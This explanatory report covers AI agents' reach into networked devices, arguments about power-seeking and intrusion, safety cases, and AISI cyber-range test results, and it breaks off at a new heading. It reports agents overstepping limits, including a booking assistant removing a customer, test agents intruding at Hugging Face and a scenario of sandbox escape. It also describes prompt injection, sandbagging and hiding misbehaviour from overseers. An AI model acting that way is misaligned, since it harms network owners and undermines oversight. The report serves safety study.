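# AI systems' access to networked devices and their capacity for cyberattack

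## What it means for an AI system to have access to networked devices

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it cannot open a file, send a message or log in to a server. In recent years, software companies have connected these models to tools that can. An AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output becomes actions on a computer, is called an agent. Businesses and private users now use agents for programming, office administration and computer security.

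An AI agent that can run software and send traffic over a network may be able to reach other networked devices, such as a colleague's laptop, a company server, a home router or the controller of a water pump. An agent without permission to use a device may still be able to use it, depending on the agent's skill and how well the owner has protected the device. A cyberattack is an unauthorised action that damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system, which means that it exposes information, alters the system or cuts off access to it. An AI agent might mount one because a criminal told it to, or because breaking in was a way to finish an ordinary task. Evidence about whether agents carry out attacks for criminals does not establish whether they would break in during ordinary tasks.

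### How text becomes action

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) gives a working definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An ordinary program called the harness runs the loop and sits between the model and the computer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, a note of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The request is text that names a tool and the values to give it. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole text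 to the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final answer.

Willison's *How coding agents work* gives the example of a weather lookup. The instructions tell the model to write a specially marked phrase containing a city's name whenever it needs a forecast. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model writes the phrase. The harness detects the phrase, looks up the weather and adds the result to the next prompt, which the model uses to answer the user.

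So the model never touches a device. It writes requests, and another program with access to a real machine carries them out. Anyone who wants to block an action can therefore do so in the harness, after the model requests it and before it happens. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes more than its closing message, and that the main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. The loop doesn't ensure that the message matches those changes, so an agent's report of its own work should be treated with caution. The same applies to stated intent, which is the aim given by a system, its instructions or its developer.

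How far an agent can act depends first on its tools. A weather lookup can only fetch the weather. Most programming agents also have a tool that runs whatever commands the model writes, and Willison ranks such tools as the most powerful. A command line gives access to nearly everything the computer can do, including contacting other computers. Tools from outside suppliers extend an agent's reach further. Bolin notes that Codex's restrictions on files and network cover only its built-in command tool, and that any tool a user adds has to enforce its own limits.

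Every command also runs under some account. Access control has three parts: identifying the account, authenticating it, and authorising what it may do. A credential is the proof used to authenticate an account, such as a password, a key or a token issued by a service. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks how each part should work for agents and leaves much open. An agent may have its own identity, or it may act on behalf of a user and exercise that user's rights. The usual rule in security is least privilege, under which an account gets only the rights its job requires. The NIST draft asks how to apply this rule to an agent whose required actions nobody can fully predict at the start. It is tempting to grant such an agent too many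 rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by six cyber agencies from five countries, treats this as a central concern, arguing that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Operating system features stop the agent from changing files outside its working folder. Traffic leaving the sandbox for an outside network, called egress, has to pass through a proxy, a separate program that restricts which addresses it will connect to. Anthropic argues that both barriers are necessary. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out the machine's secret keys if egress were unrestricted, or escape the sandbox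 and gain network access if its file access were. In the cloud version, the user's sensitive credentials stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy attaches them to a request only after checking it. Sandboxes are still software that people have to write and configure, and some have failed.

In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) instead grade agents by autonomy. Their five levels run from a model that gives one response per request to a system that plans, acts and learns continuously, and they assign more security risk to each level. That ordering seems right only if the agents have the same reach. An assistant that follows preset steps with an administrator's password can do more damage to a company than a fully autonomous agent confined to an isolated machine.

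### Three routes to a device

An agent can arrive at a device because somebody granted it access, because it found a credential, or because it exploited a vulnerability.

Granted access is the least dramatic of these and probably the most common. An office agent might, for example, read and answer a manager's e-mail. The mailbox holds contracts and invoices, and other services send their password-reset links to it, so an agent that can read the mail can in practice get into other accounts as well. Outsiders can exploit this access by sending the manager an e-mail with hidden instructions, which the model may treat as part of its task. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a worse hypothetical case, in which a company gives a procurement agent broad rights over finance, e-mail and contracts. An attacker takes over one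 minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits those rights and approves payments, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted account.

An agent can gain access that nobody granted it by finding a credential. For example, a programmer might write a cloud-storage key into a piece of code to save time, then publish the code with the key still in it. Anyone who reads the file can then use the key, including an agent that opened the file while looking for something else. The agent does not have to break any defence, because the storage service accepts any valid key and cannot tell whether the holder is its owner. The six agencies see the most danger where organisations leave keys unchanged, share one key among several agents or protect keys poorly.

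In everyday use, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen official definitions, most of them broader, describing a weakness in a system, or in the procedures and controls around it, that someone could exploit or something could trigger. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. A familiar case of a vulnerability is an office router with a known flaw whose owner never installed the manufacturer's repair, or patch. Anyone can learn of the flaw from the published notice, and the router stays open to attack, possibly for years. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so even a diligent owner has no patch to install. Finding a zero-day takes original research, while using a published flaw against a neglected router may take much less work.

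These routes overlap slightly, since NIST's broader definitions also count the key in the public code as a vulnerability, because it is a weakness in procedure. The distinction is still useful because different people can close each route. The operator who granted access can narrow it, and the owner of a leaked key can cancel it. A software flaw remains until the manufacturer writes a patch and the device's owner installs it.

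An unsanctioned action is one outside the scope that the operator gave the agent. An agent can take such an action through any of these routes, even when its access is authorized. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case reported by ABC News in which an AI assistant was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve places outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it.

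### The stages of an intrusion

Reaching one device is often only the start of an attack. Specialists divide intrusions into stages, some more finely than others, but five stages cover most of the process: finding targets, getting in, gaining privileges, moving to other machines, and causing the intended effect. The work requires judgement in some places and mainly patience in others.

Finding targets means learning which machines an organisation exposes and what might be worth attacking. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) lists sources for this information, including public websites, job postings, code, leaked credentials and supplier relationships. Searching them takes patience. Choosing targets well also takes some judgement, but an attacker who does not care whom they hit can skip that step.

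An attacker who gets in has a foothold, which is control of something inside the target, however minor. Checking many machines for the same known weakness takes time but little skill, and simple self-spreading programs have done it for years. Deceiving a particular employee requires judgement about people, and finding a zero-day requires expert judgement about code.

A foothold usually gives an attacker few rights, so gaining privileges counts as a separate stage. Koch gives the example of Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that became public in 2026. Someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine, or has got a program running there, can use it to become root, the account with full control, though an outsider cannot use it over the network. Much of the work at this stage is methodical checking, but it requires judgement when no standard method works.

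Moving to other machines probably calls for the most judgement. The attacker has to make sense of an unfamiliar network, guess which machine holds what they want, and decide whether each step is worth the risk of discovery. Waiting between steps also helps, because it makes the attacker harder to notice.

The effect of an attack is what the attacker set out to do, such as copying data, encrypting it for ransom or shutting down a service. This can be quick on office machines but is often harder on operational technology, the computers that control physical processes in power grids, waterworks and factories. Stopping one of these computers may be simple, but producing a chosen physical result requires knowledge of the pumps or breakers it controls. Availability also matters more for these systems than in most offices, because people depend on services such as running water.

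Attackers have long been able to automate slow, repetitive work, but they needed skilled people for judgement. An agent can provide some of both. Koch calls the expected result "attack compression", meaning that each step takes the attacker less time, skill, money or coordination, even without any new kind of attack. His paper synthesises other people's findings and contains no new measurements. He also cautions that advanced multi-step attacks still depend on access, context, tools and an operator's judgement. How much of that judgement a model can supply is an empirical question, and the answer changes as models change.

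### Capability, propensity and opportunity

How dangerous an AI system is depends on its latent capability, its propensity and its opportunity. Latent capability is what a system could do if it tried or were well prompted, whether or not it normally does it. Propensity is how often a system takes a given kind of action without being asked. Opportunity is what the system can reach when it acts: its tools and account, unrestricted outbound network access, a key in a file, or an unpatched machine on the same network.

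An agent needs access, capability and propensity to do harm unprompted. A skilled agent that often oversteps can do nothing to a machine it cannot reach. An unskilled agent with the same propensity and wide access can do whatever damage its granted rights allow, but it will not get past a well-secured login. IEEE, the engineers' association, makes part of this point about devices when it says that a vulnerability does no harm unless a threat agent is capable of exploiting it and has a path to reach it. IEEE does not list propensity separately, perhaps because human attackers are usually assumed to be willing.

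An AI system can be a threat agent without hostile intent. NIST's glossary entry for *threat source*, which lists "threat agent" as a synonym, covers both deliberate exploitation of a vulnerability and situations that may accidentally trigger one. The six agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause restarts. When a person directs an attack, that person has the motive, and the system needs only a readiness to comply, not its own propensity to attack.

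A low propensity can sit beside a high capability, as some invented figures show. Suppose that an agent, when told to break into a certain type of server, succeeds nine times in ten. In ordinary work it attempts a break-in that nobody asked for once in 10,000 tasks. A developer who watched 500 ordinary tasks would have about a 95% chance of seeing no attempt, and might well call the agent harmless. Now let customers run a million tasks a day. The agent makes about 100 unsanctioned attempts. If a vulnerable server is within reach in one case out of ten, about nine attempts succeed every day:

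1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 9/10 = 9

Remove the reach and the figure falls to zero, with capability and propensity just as they were.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, and they probably are not. An agent may be more likely to overstep when it is stuck on a task and a key is in plain view, in which case opportunity raises propensity. A more capable system will also find opportunities that a weaker one would miss. A propensity measured in one setting may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same agent behaves with different tools, a different account or a more capable underlying model.

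## The argument that capability is a danger whatever the system intends

An AI agent that can break into other machines may be dangerous even if its developer built it for harmless work and its messages describe only that work. Philosophers and computer scientists made versions of this argument long before such agents existed. They were thinking of machines that had fixed goals and were far more capable than today's, and some of their reasoning applies only loosely to language models.

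In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) predicted that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would try to break into other machines, and that it would need no malice to do so. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), a post on his website, summarizes the reasoning that if a system's goal is to play good chess and more resources help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies to making copies of itself. On a network, both mean using more computers. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

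In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts hacking among six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his book, says an AI system could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. Bostrom calls a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, but an agent with far less skill could do a great deal of damage to a hospital.

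Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, splits the wider worry into six premises and gives each a probability. The first two are that, by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand how power works, and that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power on a scale that causes more than a trillion dollars of damage, that this will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

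### The argument in five premises

The argument about networked devices draws on all three writers, but its conclusion is more modest. It does not require a superintelligence or an attempt to take control of the world.

1. Some AI agents can get into devices that nobody gave them permission to use.
2. Access to more devices helps with almost any goal, so an agent, or a person directing one, will often have a reason to use that skill.
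3. Stated intent does not reliably rule out such use.
4. People run agents so often that an action with a small chance per run will probably happen.
5. Some of the devices within reach are weakly protected, and important enough that an intrusion would do serious harm.

If all five hold, an agent with both skill and reach is a hazard whatever anyone says about its purpose. Safety then has to come from limits on its skill or reach, or from much stronger evidence about its behaviour than a statement of purpose. A skilled agent could still be perfectly well behaved, but it would be difficult to know that it was.

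Tests can determine whether agents have the skill to carry out cyberattacks, and the harm from a break-in depends on the condition of the world's routers, pumps and hospital servers. The premises about usefulness, intent and repetition rest more on reasoning, and each has weaknesses.

### Why machines serve almost any goal

A networked device can offer computing power, storage, information, money, credentials for other accounts, or control of something physical. Most tasks would be easier with at least one of these. An agent with a slow calculation to run would finish sooner with a second server, and an agent looking for a supplier's lowest price would find it in the supplier's own database. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

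Carlsmith limits his version of the hypothesis to systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful task, make plans using a model of the world, and accurately represent what they would gain from power. If such a system plans in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, he expects that by default it will also seek power in ways they did not intend. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. An agent with more options is more likely to have one that achieves its objective, and each additional machine gives it more options.

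As evidence, Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide and seek. The hiders scored by staying out of sight and the seekers by spotting them. Neither team got a direct reward for handling the blocks and ramps in the arena, but both learned to seize them, and the hiders learned to lock ramps away from the seekers. Carlsmith concedes that the environment was very simple, and the experimenters seem to have set it up to see whether tool use would emerge. The experiment shows that training can produce resource-gathering that nobody rewarded directly, but not how often a language model would break into a system rather than just ask for more computing time.

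A system might also not seek a resource that would be useful to it. Carlsmith himself calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim that could turn out false. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and schemes to supply only one of two towns, but never considers plans that involve gaining power for itself. Training might produce such systems, because developers will penalise any power-seeking they can observe. He doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to keep overlooking plans it knew enough to recognise as useful.

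Others object that most people don't behave like Omohundro's robot. Carlsmith answers that people's restraint depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Taking over a neglected server may require so little effort from a skilled agent that it is more like picking up the cheque than founding the company.

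*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research group at Utrecht University, disputes that existing AI systems are goal-seeking in Omohundro's sense. The objection was fair for the software of 2018 and still has some force, since a language model may have no lasting goal. However, once a harness runs the model in a loop, it keeps choosing actions until a task is finished, and the argument about devices depends only on this behavior.

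The premise is too broad. Breaking into a system takes time, often fails and risks discovery, so an agent with a permitted route to its goal has little reason to try. The incentive to break in should be strongest when the permitted route is blocked and an unpermitted one is easy.

### Why stated intent is weak assurance

What an agent says about its aims may not match what it does, and training can make the mismatch worse. Carlsmith notes that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. He also expects more capable systems to be better at predicting what their overseers look for, so a fall in observed misbehaviour could mean either that they are behaving better or that they are hiding misbehaviour better.

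A developer or user can also be sincere about a goal and still specify it badly. Suppose a manager tells an agent to make sure that every branch office completes its backup tonight, and one office's server rejects the agent's login. The manager assumed that the agent would report the problem, but the instruction doesn't rule out getting into the server some other way, and an agent judged on completed backups has a reason to do it. An unskilled agent would have to give up, so the manager's omission matters only because the agent is capable.

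A model can also be stolen. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model on their own hardware. The thief can remove the developer's standing instructions, filters and logs, and can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The copy is as skilled as the original, but the developer has no control over it. The same is true of copies made from published weights.

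Finally, developers design agents to follow users' instructions, and those instructions may override the developer's. A user can claim to own the server the agent is about to test, and the agent usually cannot check. Outsiders can also give the agent instructions through prompt injection.

Stated intent still has some value, since a developer who means well will probably train a better-behaved agent than one who doesn't care. But a statement of intent is based on the conditions the developer had in mind, and the agent may be working under different ones.

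### Accident, misuse and the system's own goals

The same intrusion can have different causes. Suppose an agent has entered a hospital's records server without permission. It may have been an accident, if the operator typed the wrong address range and the agent tested somebody else's machines. It may have been misuse, if a criminal told the agent to get the records. Or the agent may have been pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended, and taken over the server to get more computing power.

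Carlsmith uses the example of an AI system on an electricity grid to distinguish a malfunction from the worse case of a system seeking power. A system that cuts off one town during storms because of a fault in its objectives does harm without trying to gain power, whereas one that hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists being removed from the grid, is trying to gain it. He compares ordinary technological disasters to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An agent that works against people, by contrast, may adapt to each countermeasure.

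Different causes call for different remedies. Clearer boundaries and better configuration prevent many accidents but do little to stop a criminal. Checks on customers and refusals by the model work against misuse but would not stop an agent that does harm when its customer asked for something harmless. A firewall between the agent and the hospital helps in every case, which is why reach is so central to the argument. The cause can also be hard to identify. The backup agent that forces its way into a branch server could count as an accident caused by the wording of its instructions or as the pursuit of an unintended goal, and its logs might not show which.

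### How rare actions add up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an unsanctioned intrusion in any one run, and that customers start 50,000 runs. Suppose also that the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single run passes without an intrusion is 0.9999, and the chance that all of them do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 50,000 times. The rest is the chance of at least one intrusion:

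1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.993

The chance of at least one intrusion is about 99.3%, and the average number of intrusions is five. To bring that chance below 1% over the same number of runs, the developer would have to reduce the rate to about 1 in 5 million. A rate that low would be very hard to show by testing alone. If a tester sees no intrusion in N independent runs, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below roughly 3/N, so they would need about 15 million runs without an intrusion, all under conditions that match real use.

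In practice the runs would not be independent, because copies of an agent share the same weights and a customer may give many of them similar work on the same network. If the average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the runs come in 500 groups of 100 and either every agent in a group intrudes or none does, the probability of any intrusion falls to about 4.9%. Each time it happens, though, 100 agents take part. At the extreme, if a flaw affects either all 50,000 runs or none, the probability of any intrusion is 1 in 10,000, but the result would be 50,000 intrusions.

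The average is five in all of these cases. If runs resemble one another, the 99.3% figure overstates how soon the first incident will come, and the average doesn't show how bad the worst day could be. A record without incidents is also less informative, because 50,000 uneventful runs of nearly the same task are weaker evidence than 50,000 runs of different tasks.

The rate falls if the developer notices the first intrusion and stops the runs, and it rises if agents can share a way in, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

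### Showing that a system cannot do the harm

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by showing that the agent lacks the skill. The usual format is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an "inability argument" that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument does not depend on the system's intent. Stolen weights and malicious users also matter much less, provided that the thief cannot train the system to acquire the missing skill.

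Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They begin with risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. In their main example, a person without technical training uses the AI system to match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They recommend that developers first test the risk models with the simplest attacks, since a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

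Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are test problems that stand in for the real attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must get past a system's protections to find a hidden string of characters. To set the thresholds, researchers need to know how well people at each skill level do unaided. The developer then tests the AI system, ideally with the best available tools, prompts and extra training. If it scores below the apprentice threshold on both finding and exploiting flaws, the developer claims that this risk is acceptable and repeats the process for the other risks.

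The template includes "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might fail. The testers may not draw out everything the system can do, and a government with a private collection of vulnerabilities might train it better than they did. The system could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024 and proposed extra training as a partial check. They also accepted that nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not yet exist. To deal with such attacks, a developer has to watch for trouble after release and be ready to withdraw the system. Commercial pressure discourages withdrawal, and a model with published weights cannot be withdrawn.

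An inability argument falls short of proof, and Goemans and colleagues say theirs does not guarantee safety. Their template covers people who attack with an AI system's help. They left autonomous attacks to later research because they considered them still speculative.

Its larger limitation is that it no longer applies once a system can carry out the attack. Goemans and colleagues describe two other kinds of argument that could still apply. A control argument is that the safeguards around the system prevent it from doing the harm, and a trustworthiness argument is that the system could do the harm but consistently won't. A control argument still doesn't depend on the system's intent, but the safeguards now have to withstand a skilled agent, which might exploit a sandbox flaw that a weak agent would never have found. A trustworthiness argument depends on the system's propensity to do harm,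 and the run-count calculation shows how low a propensity a developer might have to demonstrate. For a widely used agent that is skilled at attacking, developers will probably have to rely mainly on control.

### When an agent can run a whole campaign

In a scenario study of March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examined an extreme case of what could go wrong if control failed. The study is about the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", an AI system that can plan and carry out a sustained attack from beginning to end without human supervision. To qualify, a system must at least be able to carry out an operation that would take about ten experienced hackers several months and up to a million dollars, roughly the level of a sophisticated criminal group.

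An AI agent acting without a human operator would need more than skill at breaking into computers. It would also have to set up and maintain the computers it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defenders responded. If a criminal or a government were operating the agent, they could do some of this for it.

In March 2026 the Institute's researchers judged that no existing system could automate a sophisticated operation from end to end. They also made a rough projection, which they call a sketch, based on the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. If that length kept doubling every seven or eight months, it would reach a working month in late 2028 for software tasks and in the second quarter of 2030 for cyberattack tasks. These dates are very sensitive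 to the pace, and doubling every four months would put both in the second half of 2027. But a system that succeeds only half the time may be far too unreliable for an attack in which one mistake alerts the defenders, so the capability to automate such attacks could arrive later.

The study describes three ways for operators to lose control. The agent's behaviour may depart from their goals, as when a system built to disrupt a military network spreads to civilian hospitals. An adversary may take over its communications and redirect it. Or many agents may interact in ways that nobody predicted, much as automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010. In an invented scenario set in 2029, an American intelligence agency tests a prototype that has access to its own weights. The agent finds a flaw in the sandbox and escapes into a classified network. Months later, investigators recognise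 its methods in attacks around the world.

The researchers acknowledge that escape alone would not make such an agent a lasting threat. Early versions might fail to pay for their own computing and stop running. An agent that did support itself would have to keep its objectives from drifting and resist its former operator, who may have built in a way to shut it down. Even then, steady pressure from the authorities might limit the number of agents, as it does with cybercriminals. The researchers worry more about cases where these limits might fail, such as an agent that learns to improve itself cheaply or one that finds protection from a weak or hostile state. They describe these cases as unlikely and highly speculative. As evidence for the argument about capability, the study is most useful for identifying the many conditions that would have to be met for an intrusion to become a permanent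 loss of control.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI behind much of this reasoning. They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that may transform society but remains a tool. They write that utopian and dystopian accounts both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea. They discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk.

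This is a serious challenge when applied to networks. A model's skill has no effect until somebody connects the model to something, and people decide what to connect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it and their spread through society. He stresses that there is a large gap between a model and a useful product. Before a model becomes a useful product, companies can learn what goes wrong, narrow permissions and add checks.

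Limiting the skill may also be the wrong remedy. An agent that can find flaws in a program can find them for the program's owner, who has the source code and can repair them. A defender's request may look the same as an attacker's, so a model that refuses one will often refuse the other. Better defences, by contrast, work against every attacker, including humans and AI systems whose developers ignore the rules.

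Intelligence does not automatically bring power either. The reading-group guide to Bostrom's book quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that the large growth in brain size before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in control over the world. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to a human as an elephant does to a mouse. Carlsmith partly agrees, writing that an AI system's hacking ability should be judged against the defences of its own time, which other AI systems may have strengthened.

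*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, says the essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true. That may be so, but it doesn't show whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The stronger replies concern timing and unequal protection.

If new technology spreads slowly, defences do too. A software company may install a security patch the day it is released, while a small water utility may take a year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that regional utilities and healthcare providers have struggled to adopt even current good practice. Criminals can use a new model without going through a procurement process, so slow adoption could leave a long period in which attackers have the new tools and many of their targets don't.

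Safeguards added at deployment also come too late for some of the danger, because developers run agents with tools during training and testing. The agents that entered Hugging Face were being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test is a kind of deployment and needs the same controls. That seems right, and it brings the two sides close together in practice, since both would restrict what an agent can reach. They still disagree about whether developers should ever hold back a capability because the defences are not ready. The answer depends on how quickly the most poorly defended important targets can improve their defences.

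### The restraint of human hackers

Skilled human hackers have existed for decades. Governments employ many of them, and criminals have strong financial motives, yet their attacks have seldom caused a catastrophe. If capability were so dangerous in itself, one would expect more catastrophes. This is probably the best empirical argument against alarm, because it rests on long experience with real networks.

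Part of the explanation is that large-scale destruction is hard, because systems differ, operators notice failures, and staff restore service from backups or by hand. Those obstacles would slow an AI agent too.

The limits and motives of human attackers also help explain why cyberattacks have not done more damage. Skilled people are scarce, and each can attack only a limited number of targets. Criminals generally want a victim who can pay, and they fear prison. Governments fear retaliation and rarely aim to do all the damage they could. An AI agent can run in thousands of copies, and neither prison nor retaliation threatens it directly. Its developers and operators face those threats only if investigators can trace the attack to them.

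Human restraint has also failed to prevent some large accidents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy cites the Morris worm of 1988, a self-spreading program that infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet within a day, and the later NotPetya attack, which also spread more widely than its makers appear to have expected. Both show that an attack can go far beyond its makers' intentions even when the program cannot plan, though the networks did recover.

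The human record is therefore good evidence against the claim that one capable, uncontrolled agent would probably cause a disaster on Carlsmith's scale. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of a hospital losing its records or a town its water for several days.

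## Controlled tests of how well AI systems attack networks

Researchers can test directly whether AI agents are able to get into devices without permission. They build a target, tell an agent to attack it and record how far the agent gets. This measures the agent's latent capability rather than its propensity to attack, because the agent is told to attack.

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. AISI and other testers use single-skill challenges, which each pose one self-contained problem, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link many steps together. Testers can also convert results into a cyber time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the attack tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

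### Single-skill challenges

Most of these challenges use the capture-the-flag format that Goemans and colleagues chose for their safety case, in which the agent searches for a hidden string of characters. Testers fix the target, the agent's tools, the number of attempts and a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An attempt succeeds if the agent finds the right string before reaching the token limit, regardless of what the agent reports about its progress.

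AISI grades its challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses four levels: "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst with little security knowledge), apprentice (one to three years in security), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (more than ten). The tasks include finding flaws in software, exploiting websites and working out what a program does without its source code.

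Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert task. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level, scoring 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The order of the two models means little because there are few expert tasks (eight in the 70-task version of the suite that AISI uses for comparisons over time) and the two published scores for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 percentage points, more than the 2.8 points between the models.

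Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a late-2025 assessment by a company that tests models' attack skills, shows the same rise. On Cybench, a public set of challenges, the best score went from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Solutions to public challenges can end up in training data, so a model may be recalling an answer rather than working it out. For this reason, Irregular also keeps a private set. On the private set's hard challenges, which involve work such as combining several vulnerabilities, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise partly to better harnesses and training data.

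Even so, Irregular thought at the time that models fell well short of carrying out an intrusion alone. The models wrote correct commands and read logs competently, but in large, untidy environments they lost track of what they had already tried and misjudged when to abandon a plan. Testers can see these failures only by giving the agent a whole network to attack.

### Crossing a simulated company

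AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test how well AI systems attack networks. It simulates a company's network, with about 20 machines divided among four sections. AISI built in a 32-step attack path that runs from looking around the network to taking full control of it. The agent starts inside the network. Every model faces the same machines, flaws and starting point, and AISI stops each run at a set number of tokens. It then records how many steps the agent completed and whether it finished all 32.

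AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest of the seven, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest. The best single run, with a larger token budget, completed 22 steps. Models did much worse on a second, seven-step range that simulates an industrial control system.

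A count of steps can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. The best run completed 22 steps of the corporate attack, or 69% of them. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need roughly six hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so the run covered only about 43% of the work. AISI's later publications put the total at about 20 hours.

Two months after the newest of the seven models came out, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI's first report on GPT-5.5 had put it at 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch.

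By the summer, four closed models had finished the range, and so had Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced as an open-weight model. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and report that it finished once in ten attempts and that its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

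| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps out of 32 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

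With only ten attempts, a model that finishes 3 could have a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence), and one that finishes 6 could have a rate of about 26% to 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview might therefore be partly luck. The improvement from GPT-4o's average of fewer than two steps to the first complete attacks about twenty months later is much too large to be luck, though larger token budgets account for some of it.

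### What a larger budget buys

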